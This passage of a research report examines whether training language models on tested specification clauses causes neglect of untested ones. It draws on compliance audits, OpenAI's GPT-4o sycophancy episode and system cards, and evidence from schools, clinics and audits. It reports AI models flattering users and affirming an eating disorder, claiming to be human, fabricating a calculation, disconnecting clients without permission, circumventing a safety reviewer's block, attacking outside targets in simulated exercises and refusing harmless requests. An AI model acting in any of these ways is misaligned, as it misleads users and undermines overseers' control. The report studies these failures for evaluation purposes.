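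Results for individual clauses would matter even if carry-over is good on average. Of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 evaluations, 3 (about 6 percent) got significantly worse. If the 225 statements in OpenAI's suite behaved the same way, about 13 would decline while the average went up. Clauses may not behave like evaluations, so the true number could be much lower or higher, and it can't be worked out from an average.

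## Compliance results and failures in released models

Unlike the researchers who ran the training experiments, outsiders rarely know which rules a released model was trained on. They do have compliance results that cover whole specifications and several generations of models. On most measures, newer models follow the specifications better than older ones, but compliance with some individual rules has fallen from one version to the next. The best-known case is a rule against flattery, which GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, began to break conspicuously in April 2025.

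### OpenAI's scores on its own suite

Guo and Wolfe tested their 225 clauses with 596 short conversations, covering every section of the Model Spec that concerns text. Unlike "Instant" models, "Thinking" models reason before they answer.

| Model | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

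In almost every top-level section of the specification, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with at least 10 points between them. The gap was almost 30 points in the section on doing the best work. This counts against the idea that OpenAI improved compliance with some sections at the expense of others. A section's score can still rise while compliance with one of its clauses falls, and with two or three prompts per clause the suite could easily miss that.

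Compliance has not clearly improved since GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on about 12 fewer prompts than GPT-5 Thinking, a difference that could be chance. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the earlier rise to changes in the Model Spec, since the suite grades older models on rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the judge, and a judge may favor answers like its own. Checking the rubrics against human labels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

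The scores are a poor measure of how often a model breaks the rules in practice, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The suite also leaves out images, agentic tasks, long conversations and adversarial prompts, so the 89 percent applies only to short, ordinary text chats, where a model is probably least likely to break them.

### Audits by outsiders

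In 2025, an earlier audit by Ahmed and colleagues covered 118 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, an older version of Anthropic's constitution, and the rules for Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. Their minimum standard was that each developer's model should satisfy the developer's own rules, with that same model as the judge. Anthropic's model did so 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation and on advice in regulated fields.

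A 2026 audit by another group of researchers put models under more pressure. They divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 requirements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI agent then tried to get the model to break each requirement in conversations of up to 30 turns, which could include tool use. Afterward, an AI review confirmed or rejected each apparent violation.

| Specification | Model | Confirmed violations |
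|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| | GPT-5 | 5.1% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 3.9% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 3.6% |

The drop in violation rate from the oldest models to the newest is too large to be chance. The differences among the newest models could be chance, since GPT-5 had 10 confirmed violations and GPT-5.2 had 7. Reasoning effort mattered as much as model generation. The table gives GPT-5.2's rate at medium effort, and at low effort it was 7.1 percent.

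The same researchers also ran an automated search for single prompts that reliably made Claude models break any of 55 of the most important requirements in the constitution. It found 101 violations in Sonnet 4.5 and 106 in Sonnet 4.6, although the long conversations had shown a large improvement between those two models. Most of Sonnet 4.5's violations were needless refusals or one-sided political answers, while 72 percent of Sonnet 4.6's were fabrications. For example, one prompt was a request to calculate a monthly savings deposit that required the answer to be $154.47. Sonnet 4.6 correctly worked out $132.42, then gave $154.47 anyway and invented an adjustment to justify it.

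The search concentrates on whatever failure is easiest to trigger, so these counts aren't failure rates and don't establish that Sonnet 4.6 invents things more often than its predecessor. But a developer who had seen only the 2.0 percent figure would not have known that this failure was so easy to produce.

### Rules that set a specification apart

Much of any specification describes behavior that every developer wants, such as not helping with attacks and not lying to users, so a model can comply with those clauses without training on the document. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did. But Anthropic's models did poorly on a statement that a refusal should usually be one sentence with no moralizing, while OpenAI's models, which refused more briefly, did well.

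The 2026 audit found the same pattern when it tested models on another company's document. GPT-5.2 broke 15.0 percent of the requirements in Anthropic's constitution, about as many as Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 broke 5.6 percent of those in the Model Spec. In some cases the documents conflict. For example, Sonnet 4.6 revealed a developer's private instructions to a user, which the auditors judged acceptable under the constitution but a violation of the Model Spec.

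A rising compliance rate may therefore come mostly from the shared clauses, which improve as models get better in general. More than half of the fall in violations of the constitution, from 15.0 to 7.3 percent, came with Sonnet 4.5. The auditors believe that Anthropic had not yet begun training models specifically on the constitution by then. Neglect would be easiest to detect in the distinctive clauses, where general improvement hides it less.

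Anthropic's own adherence tests seem to concentrate on such clauses. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method, an investigator model is briefed on 40 areas where the constitution calls for something other than what a generally well-behaved model would do. It then creates scenarios that force a choice between the two, and a grader scores each from −3 to +3. Anthropic reported better adherence for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6 and described Claude Opus 5's adherence as particularly high. These results are more informative than an average over all clauses, but they don't cover distinctive clauses outside the 40 areas.

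### What still goes wrong

The 2026 auditors saw older Claude models write code for attacks on industrial systems, give in when users kept pushing, and refuse harmless requests. Opus 4.5, for instance, would not say "I love you" on a companion app whose operator had explicitly allowed affection. None of these three kinds of failure appeared in the long conversations with the 4.6 models. The constitution gives fairly clear instructions on all three.

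Most of the remaining failures involved competing instructions. Under the constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but it should also lean toward following the instructions of the business that deploys it. Given the role of a human employee at a financial firm, Opus 4.6 told a customer five times that it was a real person. Four of its seven violations were of this kind. The auditors suspect that the document is more at fault than the training. If they are right, more tests would produce more failures without clarifying which instruction should take priority.

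Other failures involved acting without permission. In a simulated night shift, Opus 4.6 noticed unusual network activity, got no reply from its human contacts for about three minutes, and disconnected 2,400 clients. The activity was a routine backup. Clause 9 of the furniture shop's specification is meant to prevent this kind of failure, which OpenAI's public suite doesn't cover. OpenAI's models had more trouble with persistent users. GPT-5.2 recognized signs of mania in a user who had gone days without sleep, declined to help plan an investor pitch, and two turns later wrote a full business plan.

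When the auditors gave models coding tools and a programmer's role on 39 scenarios, the number of scenarios they flagged fell from 14 to 6, so agentic settings did not always make compliance worse. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it is some evidence against the concern that models stop following their other training when they write code.

The remaining failures involve judgment, long tasks or admitting ignorance, which are the kinds of requirements that developers tend not to test. Developers may have neglected these requirements, or the requirements may be harder to meet. The audits can't distinguish the two explanations because nobody outside the companies knows which requirements the models were trained on.

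### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published more about one failure, sycophancy, than about any of these. The *Model Spec* (2025) clearly prohibited it in a section titled "Don't be sycophantic", which required the model not to change its position just to agree with a user and to give constructive criticism when asked for feedback. In one of its examples, a user shares a haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning this breaks the rule.

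On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

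The checks before release mostly gave good results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including those of behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not turned any of that work into a release test. It chose the favorable numbers over the experts' doubts and released the update.

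Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI changed the model's background instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day.

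In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, on May 2, it described that feedback as one of several interacting changes and disclosed that no release test had tracked sycophancy. The second explanation is more useful for understanding untested clauses because it covers a failure in how OpenAI selected the model as well as in how it trained it. OpenAI chose a version using measures that did not cover sycophancy, like the shop that ships version A because it scores better on the six tested clauses.

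This rise in sycophancy is the clearest public case of an absolute decline in compliance with a requirement that had no release test. But it isn't a clean example of tests on some clauses harming others, because the new reward measured users' approval, not compliance with other parts of the Model Spec. The main reward had also indirectly discouraged sycophancy, so the rule against it wasn't entirely outside training. Compliance with that rule depended on the balance between rewards, and no release test would have detected a shift in that balance. Neither account gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

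Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. This last change matters most for clauses that are hard to test, because a tester's unease about clause 8, for example, could block a release despite a good score on clauses 1 to 6.

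### From a missing test to a training target

OpenAI soon began testing for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the company was grading responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On its offline evaluation, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5. That drop is weak evidence on its own, because training on something close to a test makes the test less informative. Early measurements on real traffic are better evidence. They showed that sycophantic responses became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users, although OpenAI may have counted them with the same kind of grader.

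At that point, OpenAI still described emotional dependence on the model as difficult to measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied an update that October, lists new tests for it. In both cases the test came after people had recognized the problem, so the set of tested clauses partly reflects past failures.

The GPT-5 card also contains a rare comparison between tests that resemble the training and one that resembles it less. OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with something missing, such as a question about an absent image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. Three of the four evaluations closely match these situations. The fourth, AbstentionBench, is a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are badly posed or have no answer.

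| Evaluation | Failures, o3 | Failures, GPT-5 Thinking | Share of failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

This looks like relative neglect within a single requirement, the shop's clause 7. The model improved on all four evaluations, but far more on those close to its training. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, which counts failures to abstain while the other three evaluations count deceptive responses, and which may also be harder. The comparison is possible only because OpenAI described the training situations as well as the results.

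Tested rules can get worse too. The fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate content and exploitative sexual content. It also regressed on tests of whether a model puts a developer's instructions above a user's. OpenAI promised to follow up on all of these declines. Without tests, they might have lasted until users noticed.

### Mixed results in the 2026 system cards

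OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on many varied examples of how the Model Spec applies. It groups its alignment results by type of misbehavior instead of by clause, and most of them improved. When a safety reviewer blocked a command, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning such as an access error, the rate fell from 64 to 19 percent. OpenAI built both evaluations after Astra had finished training.

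OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Because these tasks weren't written to test particular rules, they can reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. The number of serious flags fell from 73 to 34 overall, but Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Results also varied between tests of whether models stay within a task's limits. OpenAI hid an unauthorized shortcut in very difficult security exercises. Astra never attacked it, while Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs. The UK AI Security Institute used simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which makes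 the result harder to apply to real use.

The critical commentary *GPT-6 Astra* argues that OpenAI should not conclude from such evaluations that a model is better aligned, only that it does better on the evaluations. OpenAI partly agrees, warning in the card that finding no failures on these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The narrower claim is the right one, but tests built after training and replays of ordinary work are still better evidence than a score the developer trained on.

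Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it goes along more often with instructions to state low-harm falsehoods. It declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A single honesty score would combine these changes, and whether it rose or fell would depend on how many prompts tested each one.

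### What developers would have to disclose

OpenAI's suite, the 2026 audit and most of the system-card results show large improvements, including on tests that the developer either did not write or built after training. These improvements are hard to reconcile with a general decline, but they don't rule out relative neglect. To detect that, an outsider needs to compare trained clauses with untrained ones, and almost no published results identify which are which.

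Chan proposes that system cards give an evaluation result for every behavior in a specification or explain why there is none. The results should follow the specification's own subdivisions, so that "do not lie" and "express uncertainty" get separate results instead of one for honesty. Chan also wants developers to publish results from after release and keep a list of significant violations. If system cards had covered every behavior in this way, a reader in early 2025 could have seen that the rule against sycophancy had no release test.

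That would reveal which clauses lack tests, but not how training on the others affected them. For that, each clause would also need a record of how the developer used its test. The shop's might look like this, with invented figures:

| Clause | Trained on the test or close imitations? | Used to choose between versions? | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect personal data | Yes | Yes | 70% | 90% |
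| 6. Keep replies short | Yes | Yes | 70% | 92% |
| 7. Admit uncertainty | No | No | 70% | 58% |
| 10. Mention past orders only when relevant | No | No | 70% | 76% |

If both columns of results came from the same prompts and judge, a reader could see that clause 10 improved less than the trained clauses and that clause 7 declined. Attributing these changes to training on clauses 1 and 6 would still require a comparison with a version of the model trained without those clauses.

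OpenAI provided part of this record for Astra by stating which evaluations it had built after training. But a model may already have been trained on the clause that a new evaluation tests. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions throughout Astra's training, so the evaluations show whether that training carried over to unfamiliar situations. They can't show what happened to clauses that OpenAI didn't train on. The record would therefore have to cover training on the tested behavior as well as on the test.

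Developers have reasons to resist. Chan notes that details of training data may be commercially sensitive, and that pressure to show good adherence could lead companies to make clauses vague or drop the difficult ones. A yes or no for each clause would reveal much less than the data, and an auditor could check the answers in confidence. It is harder to stop companies from weakening their specifications, although comparing successive published versions would at least reveal deletions.

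Such a record would also go out of date quickly. Once the shop saw clause 7 fall to 58 percent, it would probably start training on that clause, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Clause 7 would then no longer be held out, so the shop would have to update the record with each release and keep measuring other clauses it had not yet tried to improve.

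## Evidence from schools, clinics and government audits

Schools, clinics and public agencies have worked under tests that cover only part of their duties, and researchers have tracked both the measured and unmeasured parts over several years. No study has yet tracked an AI specification this way while its developer trained on some of its clauses. The older cases can show whether neglect grows with time, whether it turns into decline, and what happens when measurement stops. In most of them, unmeasured work fell behind measured work but did not get worse. The clearest decline came from audits in Chile that checked one purchasing method much more closely than another.

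### Schools

US states publish standards for what students should learn in each grade and test some of those standards every year. The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), a federal law signed in 2002, made schools answerable for the results. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) examined results for individual questions on three states' mathematics and English tests. The tests predictably drew a large share of their points from a small number of standards and consistently left others out. Students did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years. Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers had concentrated on the skills they expected to be tested.

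The main weakness is that states don't choose which standards to test at random. They may test a skill often because it is central to the subject, and teachers would probably spend more time on such a skill anyway. The data also can't show whether students got worse at the standards that never appeared, because no student answered a question on them. Finding out would require testing those standards when teachers don't expect it, as a developer does with held-out clauses.

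### Paying family doctors for some kinds of care

Medical records avoid this problem because doctors write down much of what they do whether or not anyone pays for it. In 2004, the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on 146 indicators. Seventy-six of these covered clinical care, such as checking the blood pressure of patients with diabetes.

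Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They selected 42 activities, 23 that the scheme paid for and 19 that it did not. For each activity, they projected the share of eligible patients who would receive it from the trend in the three years to March 2003, then compared that projection with the actual share. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

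| Activity | Number of indicators | Gap from trend, year 1 | Gap from trend, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, paid | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurements, unpaid | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, paid | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unpaid | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, unpaid care was close enough to its trend that the gaps could be chance. By the third year, it was significantly below trend. An evaluation that stopped after twelve months would have found large gains and missed the later shortfall.

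Even so, unpaid care mostly kept improving, though less than paid care. For example, 46 percent of patients with high blood pressure had a blood glucose test on record before the scheme. Four years later 78 percent did, but the earlier trend pointed to 91 percent. Between 2002–03 and 2006–07, the rates for 14 of the 19 unpaid activities rose, and none of the other five fell by more than two percentage points. A simple average of the published rates rose by about 30 points for paid measurements and about 20 for unpaid ones.

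The estimated size of the neglect depends on how the earlier trend would have continued without the scheme. The scheme began across the whole country at once, so there were no unpaid practices to compare with, and progress might have slowed anyway as rates approached 100 percent. Doran and colleagues partly checked their method by using the first two years of pre-scheme data to predict the third, and the predictions were close. This supports extending the trend by one year, but the main comparison extends it by four.

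Among the unpaid activities, six of the ten prescribing indicators credited doctors for *not* giving a drug, such as an antibiotic for a cough. Doran and colleagues worried that a scheme built around recommended care would draw attention away from these safety rules, much as rubrics that mostly reward including things let a model break rules about what to avoid. In their figures, however, only one of the six was significantly behind trend, by 0.3 points, and doctors withheld antibiotics more often than the trend predicted. The large shortfalls were in care that someone had to remember to give, such as treatment for osteoporosis, which was 12.8 points behind. One would expect this pattern if the cause was a shortage of time and attention.

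The scheme also improved some care it did not pay for. For example, practices recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis 11.6 percentage points more often than the trend predicted. Doran and colleagues also cite earlier studies of small groups of patients, which found that unpaid care improved somewhat in the first year for conditions the scheme covered, but not for other conditions.

Some of the gains in paid care may have been only in record-keeping. Five of the six largest first-year increases were for recording whether patients smoked, which a practice could achieve by writing down what the doctor already knew. Most practices also passed the level for maximum payment on most indicators in the first year, so they had no financial reason to improve further. Unpaid care fell behind at that point, when practices might have been expected to return to it. Keeping a rate above 90 percent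 takes work every year because patients need their checks again, and this may have left little time for other care.

### When the payments stopped

The UK later dropped many of the indicators, and Scotland ended all payments under the scheme in 2016. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the effects of starting and ending payments. One year after payments began, the median indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. For the 31 indicators that lost their payments, the median was 10.7 points below trend after one year and 12.8 points below after three.

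The falls were largest for care that needs its own appointment or procedure, such as examining the feet of patients with diabetes. Three years after payments ended, the median for seven indicators of this kind was 46.1 points below trend, compared with 2.8 points for treatments and vaccinations. Ho and colleagues had data on both the start and the end of payments for 14 groups of indicators. The median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9 points.

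Scotland provides the best comparison because it ended the payments while England continued them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones, which helps separate the effect of ending payments from that of other changes over the same years. The review includes these results.

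All these figures describe recorded care. A doctor who is no longer paid for ticking a box may still examine the patient's feet but not tick it. Prescriptions are recorded whether or not doctors are paid for them, and treatment rates fell little, so some of the larger falls may well be in record-keeping. Figures on care that lost its payment also don't show what happens to unpaid care while other care is paid for. The review's only figures on that question cover 19 indicators from one study and match those of Doran and colleagues. The UK evidence for neglect is therefore much thinner than it looks from the number of studies.

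### Nursing homes that publish some of their scores

In 2002, the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes on a website called Nursing Home Compare. The scores covered only some aspects of care. The site did not pay homes for high scores, but families could use the scores to choose a home.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had put less into care, and concluded that they may have moved effort from one aspect of care to another, as the multitask model predicts. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found the same pattern in nonprofit homes, so it can occur without a profit motive.

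*Impact of public reporting on unreported quality of care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) found more favorable results. It studied patients who had come from hospital to 13,683 nursing homes between 1999 and 2005. Overall, both the reported and unreported aspects of care improved after public reporting began. But unreported care improved at high-ranking homes and got worse at low-ranking ones, so the gap between them may have widened.

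These studies could both be right. Each covered only some of the unpublished measures of a nursing home's work, and a different choice of measures or patients could change the result. As in the UK research, it is also hard to separate the effect of publication from other changes in the same years, because the website soon covered the whole country. *Does information matter?* compared pilot states, which got the report cards first, with the rest. It found that the report cards generally had no relation to quality, though homes facing more competition improved more than homes facing less. This comparison isolates the effect of publication better, and it suggests that the average effect was small. Lu's finding is therefore evidence that absolute decline can happen in nursing homes, but not that it usually does.

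The difference Werner and colleagues found between good and bad homes is harder to dismiss, because an average over all homes would have hidden it. Low-ranking homes may have had fewer staff to spare, so that work on the published scores took time away from other work. This is a guess, but it would fit the UK pattern, in which care that took time suffered most.

### An audit checklist that discouraged auctions

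Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that audits discouraged Chile's public agencies from buying through open auctions. The agencies can instead sign a contract directly with a supplier they choose, but the government wanted more auctions because they are more competitive and harder to rig. The comptroller, which audits the agencies, had assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage auctions.

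Agencies that attract audits usually differ from those that don't, so comparing them directly would mislead. Gerardino and colleagues instead compared agencies just above and just below cutoffs that the comptroller used in 2011 and 2012 to help decide whom to audit. The cutoffs applied to a secret score that the comptroller gave each agency for its importance. Agencies on either side of a cutoff were much alike, but those above it were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit. The comparison used 1,002 yearly records from agencies near the cutoffs.

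Agencies just above a cutoff spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their budget through auctions, which normally accounted for about two-thirds of spending. Almost all of that money went into direct contracts. More than half of this increase was justified as an emergency, a reason officials are known to overuse. New suppliers also won fewer contracts. Prices rose by about 10 to 15 percent, but Gerardino and colleagues could measure this only for a small set of standardized goods for which agencies had switched methods the most.

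To find out why, the comptroller carried out extra audits of 105 contracts at 18 agencies in 2015 and recorded every check. The auction figures below, except the rate per check, are adjusted for the size and type of purchase.

| | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 19 | 51 |
| Violations found per contract | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Violations per 100 checks | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of a formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

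Officials committed about as many violations per check with either method. Auctions looked worse because they have more steps, which gave the auditors more to check. A recently audited official would have learned that running an auction was riskier, even though the government wanted officials to use auctions. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73 percent rated the consequences of such violations as at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary.

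This is an absolute decline in something the audits were supposed to protect. Auditors did check whether an agency had chosen the right method, but that was one item among dozens, and the rest of the list discouraged that choice. Gerardino and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Audits were no less likely the following year, so agencies could not expect to escape scrutiny then. The audits also took a median of only five hours of an officer's time, so they did not leave officials too busy to run auctions.

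The study's weakest part is its estimate of the effect's size. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an audit only modestly, so the 7 to 9 points measured at the cutoff must be scaled up to estimate the effect of an audit itself. The result is a shift of 38 to 49 points away from auctions, which Gerardino and colleagues consider suspiciously large, and they warn that their data can't support a precise figure. The direction of the effect is much better established. The effect also halved in the second year, perhaps because many of the agencies below the cutoff had by then been audited themselves or heard about the checklist from colleagues.

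A test suite for a language model can create the same incentive. Suppose the furniture shop fails any reply that breaks a clause, and the assistant has a 5 percent chance of breaking each clause that applies. A full answer about a late order might involve six clauses and would pass 74 percent of the time, while handing the customer to a member of staff might involve only one and would pass 95 percent of the time. Training on this pass rate would teach the assistant to hand over customers it could have helped.

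A rubric that gives points for each item has the opposite effect because, as the medical experiments found, longer answers collect more points. So the shop has to check which kinds of reply its checklist makes risky, rather than assume that a longer checklist is safer. Refusing is probably a low-risk choice, since a refusal contains little that a judge can mark as wrong. This could be one reason refusals rose in OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits, though nobody has tested this.

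### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison fits the model's developers best, because their time and computing power are limited, as a clinic's appointments are. The UK experience suggests that the harm to untested clauses would be hard to see at first and would appear over several releases as slower progress on those clauses. It also suggests that clauses requiring extra work from the developer would be affected most, while the model might still follow simple prohibitions reasonably well.

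The comparison is much weaker for the model itself. Taking a patient's blood pressure doesn't affect how well a nurse gives vaccinations, except by using up time. But a language model's behaviors all depend on the same weights, and the experiments with ethical advice and with bad medical advice found much stronger links between behaviors. Spillover in AI could therefore be much larger than in these institutions, in either direction, and it could appear after a single training run instead of three years.

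A trained model also keeps its behavior until further training, whereas clinics stopped doing (or recording) some checks soon after the payments ended, because each check needs fresh effort. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that nursing homes even slacken after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches. For a developer, the risk of dropping a test therefore comes with the next model. If the shop drops its test for clause 3 because the assistant always answers in the customer's language, the current assistant will keep doing so, but its replacement might not.

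Chile's officials learned what the auditors looked for, worried about their careers and changed their methods. Reinforcement learning can produce the same shift in a model that doesn't understand its tests or reason about them. A developer therefore can't rule out this kind of distortion by showing that the model doesn't intend to game its tests.

Developers could also use the UK study's method of comparing results with the earlier trend. Suppose three successive versions of the shop's assistant followed clause 7 in 60, 65 and 70 percent of replies, and the next version, the first trained on the six tested clauses, follows it in 72 percent. That is an improvement on the previous version, but it falls short of the 75 percent expected from the trend, which suggests neglect.

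Doran and colleagues could draw such a trend only for care that doctors had recorded. A developer that keeps its old models doesn't have this limit, because it can write a test today and run it on all of them. Guo and Wolfe did something close to this when they graded GPT-4o on rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. The shop would still be assuming that compliance with clause 7 would have kept improving at the same rate without those rewards. Doran and colleagues could not check that kind of assumption, but the shop could, by comparing its model with a copy trained without the rewards.

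## What a clause-coverage percentage leaves out

A developer might report that its tests cover 60 percent of the specification's clauses and that the model complies with the tested clauses 95 percent of the time. These figures don't measure compliance with the other 40 percent of clauses, so they don't show that the model follows the whole specification about 95 percent of the time, or even a little less.

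### The range of possible compliance

Let c be the clause coverage, p the compliance rate on the tested clauses and u the rate on the untested ones. If every clause counts equally, overall compliance is

cp + (1 − c)u.

Nobody has measured u, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall compliance could be anything from cp to cp + 1 − c. With c at 0.6 and p at 0.95, that is 57 to 97 percent. The range is 40 points wide because 40 percent of the clauses have no test. Better results on the tested clauses raise both ends equally, so even a perfect score would leave a range of 60 to 100 percent. To narrow the range to 10 points, the furniture shop would have to test nine of its ten clauses.

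The extremes are unrealistic, since hardly any assistant ignores four clauses completely. If the shop assumes that compliance with the untested clauses is between 50 and 95 percent, the range narrows to 77 to 95 percent. But the shop should state this assumption, because the tests don't support it.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant starts by following all ten clauses 80 percent of the time, and the shop then spends a year training it on the tests.

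| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clause coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Compliance with the six tested clauses | 80% | 95% |
| Compliance with the four untested clauses (unknown to the shop) | 80% | 60% |
| Compliance with all ten clauses (unknown to the shop) | 80% | 81% |

The shop would announce an improvement of 15 points, but the overall rate would have risen by only 1. The tested clauses add 9 points to the overall rate (60 percent of 15), and the untested ones subtract 8 (40 percent of 20). The shop can deduce from its own results only that the overall rate was between 48 and 88 percent before and is between 57 and 97 percent now. The rate may have fallen by as much as 31 points or risen by as much as 49.

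Coverage can also rise without any new testing. If the shop splits clause 1 into separate clauses on addresses, order histories and payment details, and its existing prompts already cover all three, coverage rises from 6 of 10 clauses (60 percent) to 8 of 12 (67 percent). Researchers have divided versions of OpenAI's Model Spec into 46, 197 and 225 requirements, so coverage figures based on different lists aren't comparable.

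Adding a useful test can lower the average compliance rate. If the shop adds a test for clause 7, which the assistant follows 60 percent of the time, coverage rises to 70 percent, but average compliance on the tested clauses drops from 95 to 90 percent, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A developer that advertises this average therefore has a reason not to write the test.

### Why the tested clauses don't represent the rest

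If the shop had drawn its six clauses at random and never trained on them, their compliance rate would be a fair but imprecise estimate for all ten. But developers tend to test the clauses that are easiest to check, and then train most on those.

Training can make the estimate inaccurate even if the tested clauses were initially representative. The tested rate exceeds the overall rate by (1 − c)(p − u). In the table, that difference is zero before training and 14 points afterward. If the shop had graded all ten clauses at the start, it would have found the six tested clauses perfectly representative, but that finding would have been badly out of date a year later. A developer that checks its suite against the full specification has to repeat the check for each new model.

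The choice of clauses can also bias the estimate downward. A suite made up of past failures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, would at first make a model look less compliant than it is. Unless a developer explains how it chose the clauses, outsiders can't be sure whether the estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

### Few prompts per clause

Under the usual definition, a clause counts as covered if a single prompt tests it. OpenAI's 596 prompts for 225 clauses average about 2.6 per clause. A model that follows a clause 70 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of passing three independent prompts. If it followed all 225 clauses at that rate and each had three prompts, it would pass every prompt for about 77 clauses.

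Passing all three prompts is therefore weak evidence of compliance. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out only compliance rates below about 37 percent. Ruling out rates below 90 percent would require a model to pass 29 prompts in a row. For 225 clauses, that comes to 6,525 prompts, about eleven times as many as OpenAI published.

Small samples also produce false alarms. A model that follows a clause 95 percent of the time fails at least one of three prompts 14 percent of the time. A developer who trained on every clause with a failure would train partly on clauses the model already follows reliably.

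Declines are even harder to detect. Suppose compliance with one clause falls from 80 to 60 percent between versions, as it did for the shop's untested clauses. With three prompts for each version, the new version would score at least as high as the old one 46 percent of the time. The shop would need about 80 prompts for each version to detect the fall four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

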